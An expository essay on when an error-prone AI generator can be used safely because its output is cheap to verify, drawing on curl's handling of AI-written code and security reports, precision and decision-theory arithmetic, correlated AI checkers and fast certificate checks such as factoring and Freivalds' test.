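# When an unreliable AI generator is safe because its output is cheap to check

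## What it means for a generator to be unreliable and a check to be cheap

Generative AI systems produce text, program code, chemical designs and mathematical arguments that tend to look right whether or not they are. People can still make good use of a system that is often wrong if a check reliably removes the bad output before anyone depends on it. *Automation and Validation*, an essay by a consultant who has worked on drone software, says that an AI that does correct work 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided its user can tell which 10% is wrong. The system's usefulness then depends largely on how the user finds the errors, how much effort that takes, and which errors the user misses.

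The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, can check code changes more easily than security reports. When somebody proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automated jobs build and test the altered program on Linux, macOS, Windows and other systems, and some also run code analysers, according to curl's *Continuous Integration*. If a change breaks something, a job fails, and the maintainers can set the change aside until the contributor fixes it. Somebody who files a security report claims that an attacker could abuse part of the program, and no set of tests can settle whether that claim is both true and serious. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a member of the security team acknowledges each report, and the team then investigates it and accepts or rejects it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer,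 estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, that a report occupies three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each.

The same AI model may have written the code change and the report, and may be equally unreliable at both. But the maintainers can reject a great many bad code changes with little effort, while a few bad reports can take up their week.

### Counting a batch of 1,000

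The generator is the AI system, and a proposal is anything it produces for somebody to act on, such as a molecule, a proof, a code change, a report or an accusation. A check is any step that accepts or rejects a proposal before anyone acts on it, whether a program, an experiment or a person does the checking. One machine can be both a generator and part of a check. For example, the curl project uses AI bots to review code changes, so the bots are part of the check on the code. But every remark a bot makes is also a proposal, which a maintainer has to judge. Stenberg wrote in *A human in control* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that some of the remarks are wrong and that the maintainers easily dismiss those.

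Suppose a generator delivers 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are right. The base rate, *p*, is the share of proposals that are right before any check, which here is 1%. A check then accepts 9 of the 10 right proposals and 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Its true-pass rate, *t*, is the probability that it accepts a right proposal, which is 90%. Its false-pass rate, *f*, is the probability that it accepts a wrong proposal, which is 10%. The user receives 108 accepted proposals, of which 9 are right. Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are right, which is about 8%.

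In symbols:

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of the whole batch that is right and passes the check (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). The denominator adds the share that is wrong and passes (0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099), for a total of 0.108. Dividing 0.009 by 0.108 gives the same 8%.

If a check has a 90% true-pass rate and a 10% false-pass rate, nine in ten of the proposals it accepts will be right only if half of all the proposals were right to begin with. Most people will expect nine in ten from the two rates alone. The table shows the results of applying the same check to four different batches.

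| Right proposals in 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 99% |

The check judges exactly 900 proposals correctly in every row, so the user learns very little from overall accuracy. In the top row, a check that rejected everything would be correct on 990 of 1,000 proposals but would never deliver one. A check raises precision only to the extent that it accepts right proposals at a higher rate than wrong ones. Being strict is not enough, since discarding half of the first batch at random leaves about 5 right proposals among 500, and precision stays at 1%.

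The base rate also depends on what the user means by "right". In November 2026 an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. So 11% of the proposals were right if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too.

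Precision also changes over time. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Stenberg's estimate of the share of curl's security reports that were genuine fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Yet by the autumn of that year, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that invented reports had practically vanished since the spring. A precision figure measured on last year's proposals may be badly out of date, even if the check has not changed.

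Measuring *t* and *f* is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Somebody has to find out, by a more trustworthy route, which proposals were really right, and has to do so for the rejected ones too. Few organisations go back over their rejections. (The curl project at least makes this possible for outsiders, since it publishes every report after handling it, valid or not.)

An unreliable generator is one whose base rate of correct proposals is too low for anyone to act on them unchecked. The threshold depends on the stakes. *Automation and Validation* contrasts a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, with an aircraft collision avoidance system, where an occasional error could be catastrophic. A generator that is right 99 times in 100 is reliable enough for recommendations but not nearly reliable enough for collision avoidance.

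Many arrangements use two checks. A proposal that has passed the first screen and awaits confirmation is called a hit. The confirmation step is a second, more trustworthy test that the checkers apply only to hits. At curl, for example, a code change that passes the automatic jobs still needs a human reviewer's approval. In the batch above, the checkers would run the second test, which takes more work, on 108 hits instead of 1,000 proposals. If it accepts all 9 right hits and only 1 of the 99 wrong ones, precision rises from 8% to 90%.

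That depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that their mistakes don't tend to fall on the same proposals. If the 99 wrong proposals passed the first check because they were well written, and good writing also impresses the second checker, the second check may remove hardly any of them.

### What a cheap check is cheap in

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, by the same consultant, states the usual argument that an unreliable AI is acceptable when verifying a solution is far easier than generating one. For example, a user can check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, however the AI arrived at it. But "easier" and "cheap" can refer to money, expert hours, delay, or harm done by the test itself, and a check can involve little of one and a prohibitive amount of another.

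Machine time mostly costs money. Statistics from curl (2026) for the 30 days to November 24 show 37,004 test runs on 330 versions of the code, or about 29 hours of machine time per version. That is a lot of computing, but it needs no one's attention unless a test fails.

Expert hours are scarcer. Stenberg's estimate implies between 1.5 and 12 person-hours for every security report. At that rate, checkers would spend between 1,500 and 12,000 hours on the imaginary batch of 1,000 to accept 9 right proposals, or roughly 170 to 1,300 hours for each. The time a single check takes is therefore a poor guide when the base rate is low, because checkers have to examine more than a hundred other proposals for each right one they accept.

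The person who sends the proposal may do almost none of this work. Stenberg told the industry analyst Kate Holterhoff, in *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, that somebody can generate a report in moments and give the team a couple of hours of work. In earlier years, people usually spent time testing a claim before they reported it, which limited the number of reports.

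Checking capacity, the number of proposals that the available checkers can examine in a given time, is also limited. Some members of curl's security team may have only three hours a week for the whole project, so one awkward report can take up all of a member's time that week. Better proposals do not necessarily reduce the workload. When the quality of curl's reports rose in 2026, their number also rose, to more than one a day. A correct report also takes longer to deal with than an obviously foolish one, because somebody must write the repair and the public advisory.

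Checks also differ in how long they take. An average run of curl's main test suite takes about two minutes, and if a test fails on a new code change, curl's analysis service usually posts a comment within half an hour of the tests finishing. A check that needs people can take far longer. The security team accepted no reports in July 2026 because its members needed a rest, so any genuine flaw found that month had to wait. Delay matters a great deal when attackers may already know about a security hole, though it matters little for a new feature.

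Finally, the check itself can do harm. A doctor who follows up a suspicious scan with a biopsy exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding or infection, and if most suspicions are false, most of that risk is unnecessary. In a guide on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks people who report software flaws to include a script or program that the team can run to see the flaw. This saves hours of work, but running a stranger's code is prudent only on an isolated machine. In October 2026 the project began to handle minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help assess them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

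### Safe, and worth using

A generator and its check are together safe if they add no more expected harm than the process that the AI replaces or supplements. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. It includes harm from wrong proposals that the check accepts and harm from the checking itself.

An AI generator is safe in this sense if it does no more harm than people doing the same work, even if it does some. Stenberg has pointed out that blindly merging AI-written code means merging some errors, and that the same is true of code people write. Suppose human contributors make 1,000 changes to a program in a year, and 20 of those changes each introduce a serious fault. An AI system that takes over the work and also introduces 20 equally serious faults meets the standard.

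The comparison should cover the whole process, because a large number of changes can offset a low fault rate. If the AI system makes 5,000 changes at the same fault rate, it introduces 100 faults. Each change is no riskier than before, but the program's users face five times as many faults. They may also get five times as many improvements, but that affects the value of the changes, not the number of faults.

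The harm done when the check wrongly rejects a good suggestion also depends on whether the AI supplements the old process or replaces it. If an AI tool suggests extra places for a radiologist to look, a wrong rejection does no direct harm, because the radiologist still reads the scan. But if the tool replaces the radiologist, each wrong rejection may miss a tumour that the radiologist would have caught.

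Whether the AI is worth using is a separate question that depends on its overall benefits and drawbacks. A check that rejects everything makes a supplementary generator completely safe but useless. A slow, careful check may let through no errors but take more expert hours than the correct proposals are worth. An arrangement that benefits the person who runs it but harms others is more worrying. When curl publishes a vulnerability, security teams around the world patch their systems, which Stenberg has described as a huge cost that the curl project does not bear. If the project published a vulnerability that was not real, most of the harm would fall on others.

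### Three conditions for safety

A check makes an unreliable generator safe only if the check is accurate enough, it covers the harm that matters, and someone performs it before anyone acts on the output.

How accurate a check must be depends on the base rate and on the error cost ratio, *L/B*, which is the loss from accepting a wrong proposal divided by the benefit of accepting a right one. In the first batch above, the user accepts 11 wrong proposals for each right one. That is acceptable if a wrong one wastes an afternoon in the laboratory and a right one leads to a medicine, but not if each wrong acceptance puts an innocent person under investigation. Checks also differ greatly in quality. A consistency check, such as whether the inputs of a transaction equal its outputs, will catch some errors and miss others. A proof assistant, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal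 mathematical proof, would accept a wrong proof only if the proof happened to exploit an unknown bug in the assistant, which *Automation and Validation* rates as very unlikely.

A check helps only if it runs before people act on a proposal. If they act without running it, *t* and *f are* in effect both 100%, and precision drops to the base rate. In the batch of 1,000, they would act on 990 wrong proposals, however good the check is. The curl project protects its users by checking changes first. Stenberg told Holterhoff that a change goes in once the tests have passed and a human reviewer has approved it, whether or not an AI wrote it. People are presumably more tempted to act first when a check is slow or takes hours they can't spare, so such a check can also come too late.

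The last condition concerns the specification gap, which is the difference between what a check tests and what the user needs to be true. All of curl's automatic jobs can pass on a program that still contains a serious security flaw, because they test only for the faults that somebody thought to test for. In 2026 the project fixed a memory error that the tests had missed and that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Even a mathematically perfect check can leave a gap. *Automation and Validation* describes collision avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof held for two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, but the software is needed mainly for aircraft that fly less predictably.

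## Decision theory on when a checked generator adds value and when it adds risk

Accepting a generator's proposals is worthwhile if the benefit of the right ones outweighs the damage from the wrong ones and the resources spent generating and checking them all. Precision alone therefore can't determine whether to accept them. Doctors face the same problem when they treat patients on an uncertain diagnosis, and medical researchers worked out much of the theory long before anyone applied it to AI.

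### The value of one proposal

As before, *B* is the benefit of accepting a right proposal and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one, both compared with rejecting it. Let *c* be the cost of generating and checking one proposal, which the user pays whether or not the check accepts it. A share *pt* of all proposals is right and passes the check, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The net value per proposal is therefore:

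*V* = *ptB* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*

This formula is old, apart from the cost term. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) traces the idea of subtracting the losses on false positives from the profits on true positives to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

Once the check has accepted a proposal, the user has already spent *c* and only has to decide whether to act. Acting pays on average if precision × *B* is larger than (1 − precision) × *L*, which rearranges to:

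precision > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

For a checked generator to add value, more than half of the accepted proposals must be right if an error does as much harm as a success does good, and more than 99% must be right if an error does 100 times as much harm.

The same rule is easier to use in odds, meaning the number of right proposals for each wrong one. At a base rate of 1% the odds are 1 to 99. A check multiplies them by *t*/*f*, as Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves for a check whose mistakes are independent of the generator's. Acting on accepted proposals pays if:

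*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f* > *L*/*B*

The first factor describes the generator, the second describes the check, and the right-hand side describes the stakes. Since *t* can't exceed 100%, raising it from 90% to 100% improves the odds by only a ninth. Cutting *f* from 5% to 0.1% improves them fiftyfold. A check that throws away many right proposals can therefore be much the better one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, cites an AI checker of mathematics answers that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its *t*/*f* was about 2.5. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, for a *t*/*f* of about 30. At a base rate of 1%, those figures would give precision of about 2% and 23%. (The two models judged different sets of answers, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

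The table applies the rule to a generator with a base rate of 1% and a check with a true-pass rate of 90%.

| False-pass rate | Precision | Accepting pays if *L*/*B* is below | Wrong acceptances in 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.18 | 49.5 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 1 in 11,000 | 99% | 100 | 0.09 |

A false-pass rate of 5% suffices here only if the harm from an error is less than a fifth of the benefit from a success, as may be true of a failed laboratory test. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the check can accept no more than about one in every 11,000 wrong proposals.

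*V* can still be negative above this threshold, because the benefit must also cover the cost of the rejected proposals. The cost per confirmed success is *c*/(*pt*), or about 111 times *c* in the example. If *f* is 0.1% and the loss from an error is five times the benefit, wrong acceptances cancel 55% of the benefit. The remaining 45% must cover about 111 proposals, so generating and checking each one must cost less than 0.4% of *B*.

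### Reject, check or trust

Somebody who already has a proposal can reject it unread, check it, or accept it unread. Let *k* be the cost of the check alone. Accepting everything yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* per proposal, and checking yields *ptB* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *k*. Checking is therefore better than accepting everything if:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*L* > *k* + *p*(1 − *t*)*B*

The left side is the loss the user avoids by rejecting wrong proposals, and the right side includes the resources the check uses and the benefit the user forgoes by rejecting correct ones.

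At a base rate of 1%, nearly any check passes this test. But suppose the generator is right 99% of the time, an error does as much harm as a success does good, and the check passes 90% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the check would reject 9 or 10 wrong ones and 99 right ones, so the user would do better to trust the generator, even if checking took no time or money. If an error did 100 times as much harm as a success does good, the same check would be well worth using.

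Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, defined two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

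Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, 10% of patients with a clot die. With blood thinners, 2% die, so treatment saves 8 in 100. Blood thinners also kill 1% of patients who have no clot. Failing to treat a clot is therefore eight times as harmful as treating a patient without one, and if no further test is possible, the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot exceeds 1/9, or 11.1%. An X-ray examination of the veins would settle the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of patients. It is worth that risk only if the probability of a clot is between 2.5% (0.2/8) and 80% (1 − 0.2/1). The same arithmetic applies when the harms are measured in money instead of deaths.

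For a perfect check, the lower threshold is *k*/*B* and the upper one is 1 − *k*/*L*. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same thresholds for readers deciding whether to ignore, verify or trust research papers. The two thresholds meet when *k* equals *BL*/(*B* + *L*), and above that value nobody should check anything. In Habbema's example this maximum *k* is 0.89%, so an examination that killed one patient in 100 would not be justified, however uncertain the diagnosis. Kuhle also shows that the effective value of *k* rises if the number of papers grows while readers' time does not, because each check then displaces another. In that case, readers end up choosing papers by the author's reputation.

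Many human reviewers correct errors instead of rejecting the whole proposal, which changes the formula slightly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads entries from financial documents. Reviewing an entry has a lower expected loss than accepting it immediately only if the probability that it is correct is below 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*, where *r* is the share of entries still wrong after review, *k* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. If *L* is 50 times *k* and reviewers leave 3% of entries wrong, they should review any entry less than 95% likely to be correct. The right cut-off will differ between account numbers and postcodes because errors in them have different consequences.

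*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this rule. The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. With those values, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer checked more on average when it was given a higher error rate, but in almost every review it checked either nothing or everything, switching near the break-even point. This approximates the rule fairly well, although partial checks would also have had some value.

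### Decision curves

The value of *L*/*B* often differs between people who use the same check. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to compare diagnostic methods without settling on one value. They divide the value formula by *B*, which gives the net benefit:

net benefit = *pt* − (1 − *p*)*f* × *L*/*B*

A decision curve plots this quantity against the threshold probability *L*/(*L* + *B*), alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. A method is useful only where its curve lies above both.

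Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical test for men who may have aggressive prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has it, and the test is positive for 40% of the men who do and 10% of those who don't. If a doctor would do up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the threshold is 10% and *L*/*B* is 1/9. The test's net benefit is then 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero at that threshold.

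By the same figures, the test is the best of the three options only for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A patient who is very worried about cancer should go straight to a biopsy, and one who is very reluctant to have a biopsy should have neither the test nor the biopsy. The burden of the test itself narrows the range. To measure this burden, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 50, the burden is 1/50, or 0.02, and the test's net benefit at the 10% threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.01.

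So nobody can certify a check as good enough in general, even with exact figures for *p*, *t* and *f*. Its designers also should not choose a cut-off by accuracy alone. Rousson and Zumbrunn fitted a model of death from heart disease to data on 4,658 people and set its cut-off at about 31%, the point that maximised a standard measure of accuracy. They found that the net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everybody or nobody once a user's own threshold moved away from 31%.

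### How volume separates value from risk

*V* is an average per proposal, so it stays the same if the generator simply produces more proposals of the same quality. The total expected harm from wrong acceptances does not. For *N* proposals it is:

total harm = *N*(1 − *p*)*fL*

With a base rate of 1% and a false-pass rate of 0.1%, 1,000 proposals lead to about one wrong acceptance and 100,000 lead to about 99. Right acceptances rise from 9 to 900. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is five times the benefit of a right one and *c* is negligible, *V* is positive at both volumes and the operator's total gain grows a hundredfold. The harm also grows a hundredfold, and it may fall on people who receive none of the gain. To keep the harm at its original level, the operator would need to cut the false-pass rate to 0.001%.

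Easier checking encourages this growth. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sketches a search model in which additional ideas are more valuable when it is easier to find out how good each one is. Extra ideas do no harm in that model because the searcher always learns an idea's true value, but they can do harm when the check is imperfect.

The extra proposals may also be worse than the original ones. Suppose the base rate is 1% for the first 1,000 and only 0.1% for the next 99,000. The check accepts about 89 right and 99 wrong proposals from the later group, so its precision on that group is only 47%. At an error cost ratio of five, the later group loses money, even though the first 1,000 were profitable.

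*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a similar effect in programming. AI models kept writing programs for a task until one passed a set of tests. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points. When the penalty was four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. The models solved the easy tasks early, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

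A positive *V* therefore cannot show that an arrangement adds no risk. That depends on the harm done by the process that the AI replaces. Let *H*₀ be that process's expected harm over some period, and let *h* be the expected harm from performing the check once. The new arrangement adds no risk if:

*N*[(1 − *p*)*fL* + *h*] ≤ *H*₀

Here *L* should include harm to anyone, not only to the operator. Harm from wrong rejections, such as missed tumours, also belongs on the left-hand side. If the AI only supplements the old process, the harm from that process continues, so the accepted proposals have to prevent at least as much harm as the arrangement causes.

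The human contributors in the earlier example introduced 20 serious faults a year. If an AI system replaces them and proposes 5,000 changes a year, 1,000 of which contain an equally serious fault, the check may accept at most 20 of those 1,000, a false-pass rate of 2%, assuming the check does no harm. At 50,000 proposals of the same quality, the limit is 0.2%. The condition doesn't include the benefit *B*, so more valuable features can't compensate for breaching it.

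The value of a checked generator also depends on the process it replaces. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes for a task and does it from scratch whenever the check rejects the AI's version, which happens one time in ten. If checking takes 1 minute, the average time per task falls from 10 minutes to 2. If checking takes 9 minutes, the average stays at 10. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, similarly says that an AI tool is worth using even when people review all of its output if they are checking entries copied from documents, but not if the work is mostly judgement and checking it takes nearly as long as deciding afresh.

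### What a second check adds

In the batch of 1,000 with a 5% false-pass rate, only about 58 hits need confirming. Even if confirming a hit costs ten times as much as screening a proposal, confirming them all adds less than 60% to the cost of screening.

If two checks are independent, their *t*/*f* ratios multiply. Two such checks, each with *t* at 90% and *f* at 5%, turn odds of 1 to 99 into 1/99 × 18 × 18, or about 3.3 to 1. Adding the second check raises precision from 15% to 77%, but lowers the share of right proposals accepted from 90% to 81%. Scannell and Bosley (2016) apply this arithmetic to the successive stages of drug development in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. There, much depends on how closely each test's results track success in patients.

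A second check that repeats all of the first one's verdicts leaves precision at 15% and merely costs more. Most pairs lie somewhere in between. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, describes the overlap with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for identical verdicts. The probability that both checks accept a wrong proposal is then:

*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

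The table applies the formula to the same batch, with the same correlation for right proposals.

| Correlation | Right proposals that pass both | Wrong proposals that pass both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 34% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of wrong proposals that get through. The damage grows with the number of checks, because the errors that pass several checks are the ones that kind of check is most likely to miss. Han considers a case in which half of the proposals are right, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation is 0.3. After five checks, someone who assumed independence would expect 0.24% of the accepted proposals to be wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

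Some errors may fool every check of a given kind. If 1% of proposals are right and 1% of the wrong ones fool every check, the two groups are about the same size, and precision can never exceed about 50%. More checks can even reduce precision if they keep rejecting right proposals. In one of Han's examples, precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. These results come from a model that Han has tested on simulated data but not yet on the records of a working system.

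Measurements on real AI models suggest that correlated errors are a serious problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

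Han proposes making the checks less alike, for instance by using another family of models, another source of evidence or a software tool. Changing the model family may not be enough. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

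Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, using 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But this combination did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Running the program or repeating the measurement seems safer than a review by another model with similar training.

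The user doesn't have to send every hit to the better check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheap check that scores each answer and an expensive one that settles whether the answer is right. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to reject answers below one cut-off, accept those above another, and send only the middle group to the expensive check. The number of expensive checks this saves depends on how often the cheap check's score falls outside that middle range. If the cheap check gives every answer the same score, equal to the share of answers that are right, its scores are accurate probabilities but don't help sort right answers from wrong ones.

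### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that users seldom know *L*, *f* or *p*. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, acknowledges that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

The usual reply is that the decision needs only the ratio *L*/*B*, and a rough range may be enough. In the blood-clot example, Habbema points out that a doctor who is confident that the ratio of benefit to risk lies between 5 to 1 and 15 to 1 can place the treatment threshold between 6% and 16%. Only patients whose risk falls between those figures are hard to decide about. Vickers and colleagues add that if nobody can tell whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the prediction to make a decision. I think this is right about *L*/*B*, but it does not help with the false-pass rate, because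 that rate is a fact about the check rather than a preference.

Users therefore have to measure *f*, along with *p* and *t*. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats a checker's error rates as known in its theory, but notes that in practice people must generally estimate them from human-verified cases. A checker's skill at the task is a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two AI models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, yet when they reviewed a third model's answers, one ended up with 51 more correct answers than the other.

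One way to measure *f* is to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the check accepts. If the check catches all *n* planted errors, the tester can be 95% confident that *f* is below roughly 3/*n*. For 150 planted errors, that bound is 2%. With a base rate of 1% and a true-pass rate of 90%, a bound of 2% justifies acting on accepted proposals only if the harm from acting on a wrong one is less than about half the benefit of acting on a correct one. To support the limit of 1 in 11,000, the check would have to catch about 33,000 planted errors without a miss. When errors are very harmful, testing alone will rarely be enough, and the user needs some other reason to trust the check, such as a proof assistant's step-by-step verification.

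Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The 2.0% false-pass rate of AceMath-7B-RM was measured on answers that researchers had corrupted. Han argues that testers should use the generator's own mistakes, and cites a study in which 14 models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. A safer approach is to keep sending a random sample of real proposals, both accepted and rejected, to a more trustworthy check. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose does this and adjusts its cut-offs as the results come in. It keeps both kinds of error near chosen limits without assuming anything about how good the cheap check is.

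Rare catastrophes are a harder problem. Vickers and colleagues state the classical rule that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility, however small its advantage. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 wrong acceptances each cause a loss of one unit and the other causes a loss of 100,000. The average loss is about 101 units, but somebody who studies 100 past errors has a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe and estimating the average at one unit. Their estimate of *L*/*B* would then be about 100 times too low. Even a correct average is of little use to an organisation or a patient that can't survive the first catastrophe.

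An operator can respond by limiting the probability of catastrophe, whatever the expected gain. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for organising data on battery ageing, uses a milder version of this idea. It sets a target for the share of all entries that may be both automatically accepted and wrong, and sends enough doubtful entries to human reviewers to meet it.

The operator can also limit the risk of catastrophe by capping the number of proposals. If *s* is the share of wrong acceptances that are catastrophic, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *N* proposals is at most *N*(1 − *p*)*fs*, even if the errors are correlated. With *p* at 1% and both *f* and *s* at one in 1,000, an operator who wants to keep that probability below one in 1,000 can process about 1,000 proposals. If the false-pass rate *f* could be ten times higher than estimated, the cap should be about 100.

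## Theory of when checking is easier than finding

Some problems have a mathematical structure that lets answers be checked quickly and almost without error, however hard they were to find. Others can be checked this way only if the generator provides extra information with its answer. For many practical questions, nobody has a quick check.

### Two checks that anyone can follow

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, found them in September 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to running roughly 1,100 graphics processors continuously for the ten days. Checking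 the result takes one multiplication, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and the challenge number also ends in 391.

The checker doesn't need to know where the factors came from. Earlier the same month, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of a slightly smaller challenge number and revealed very little about the method. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that anyone could confirm the factor with a single division.

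Another check uses random numbers to test a matrix product. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a proposed product in about *n*² steps. Suppose a generator proposes *C* as the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two always match, so the true-pass rate is 100%.

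Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the generator proposes (4, 6) and (10, 13). There are four possible lists *r*:

| *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

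The test catches the error whenever the second number in *r* is 1, which is half the time. It catches any wrong matrix, of any size, at least half the time. If we fix every number in *r* except the one that multiplies a wrong entry, switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the mismatch in that row, so at most one of the two settings can hide the error.

Each repeat with a fresh *r* at least halves the probability of accepting a wrong product, so 20 repeats bring it below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 repeats take at most about 6 billion multiplications, while the standard method of multiplying them takes a trillion.

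Some methods are faster than the school one, and many researchers used to expect that matrices could eventually be multiplied almost as quickly as Freivalds' test checks the result. OpenAI says it proved in November 2026 that this is impossible, because the number of arithmetic steps has to grow roughly as *n* to the power of 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If the proof is correct, checking has a guaranteed advantage, but it grows slowly. The matrices have to become 16 times as wide for the guaranteed ratio between the two efforts to double.

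### Certificates

The two factors of a challenge number are a certificate, information that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly. Computer scientists use certificates to define a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" belongs to NP because the completed grid is a certificate that can be checked this way.

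P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without help. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some answers are far harder to find than to check, but nobody had proved this by late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). That month, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) then put the probability that P differs from NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

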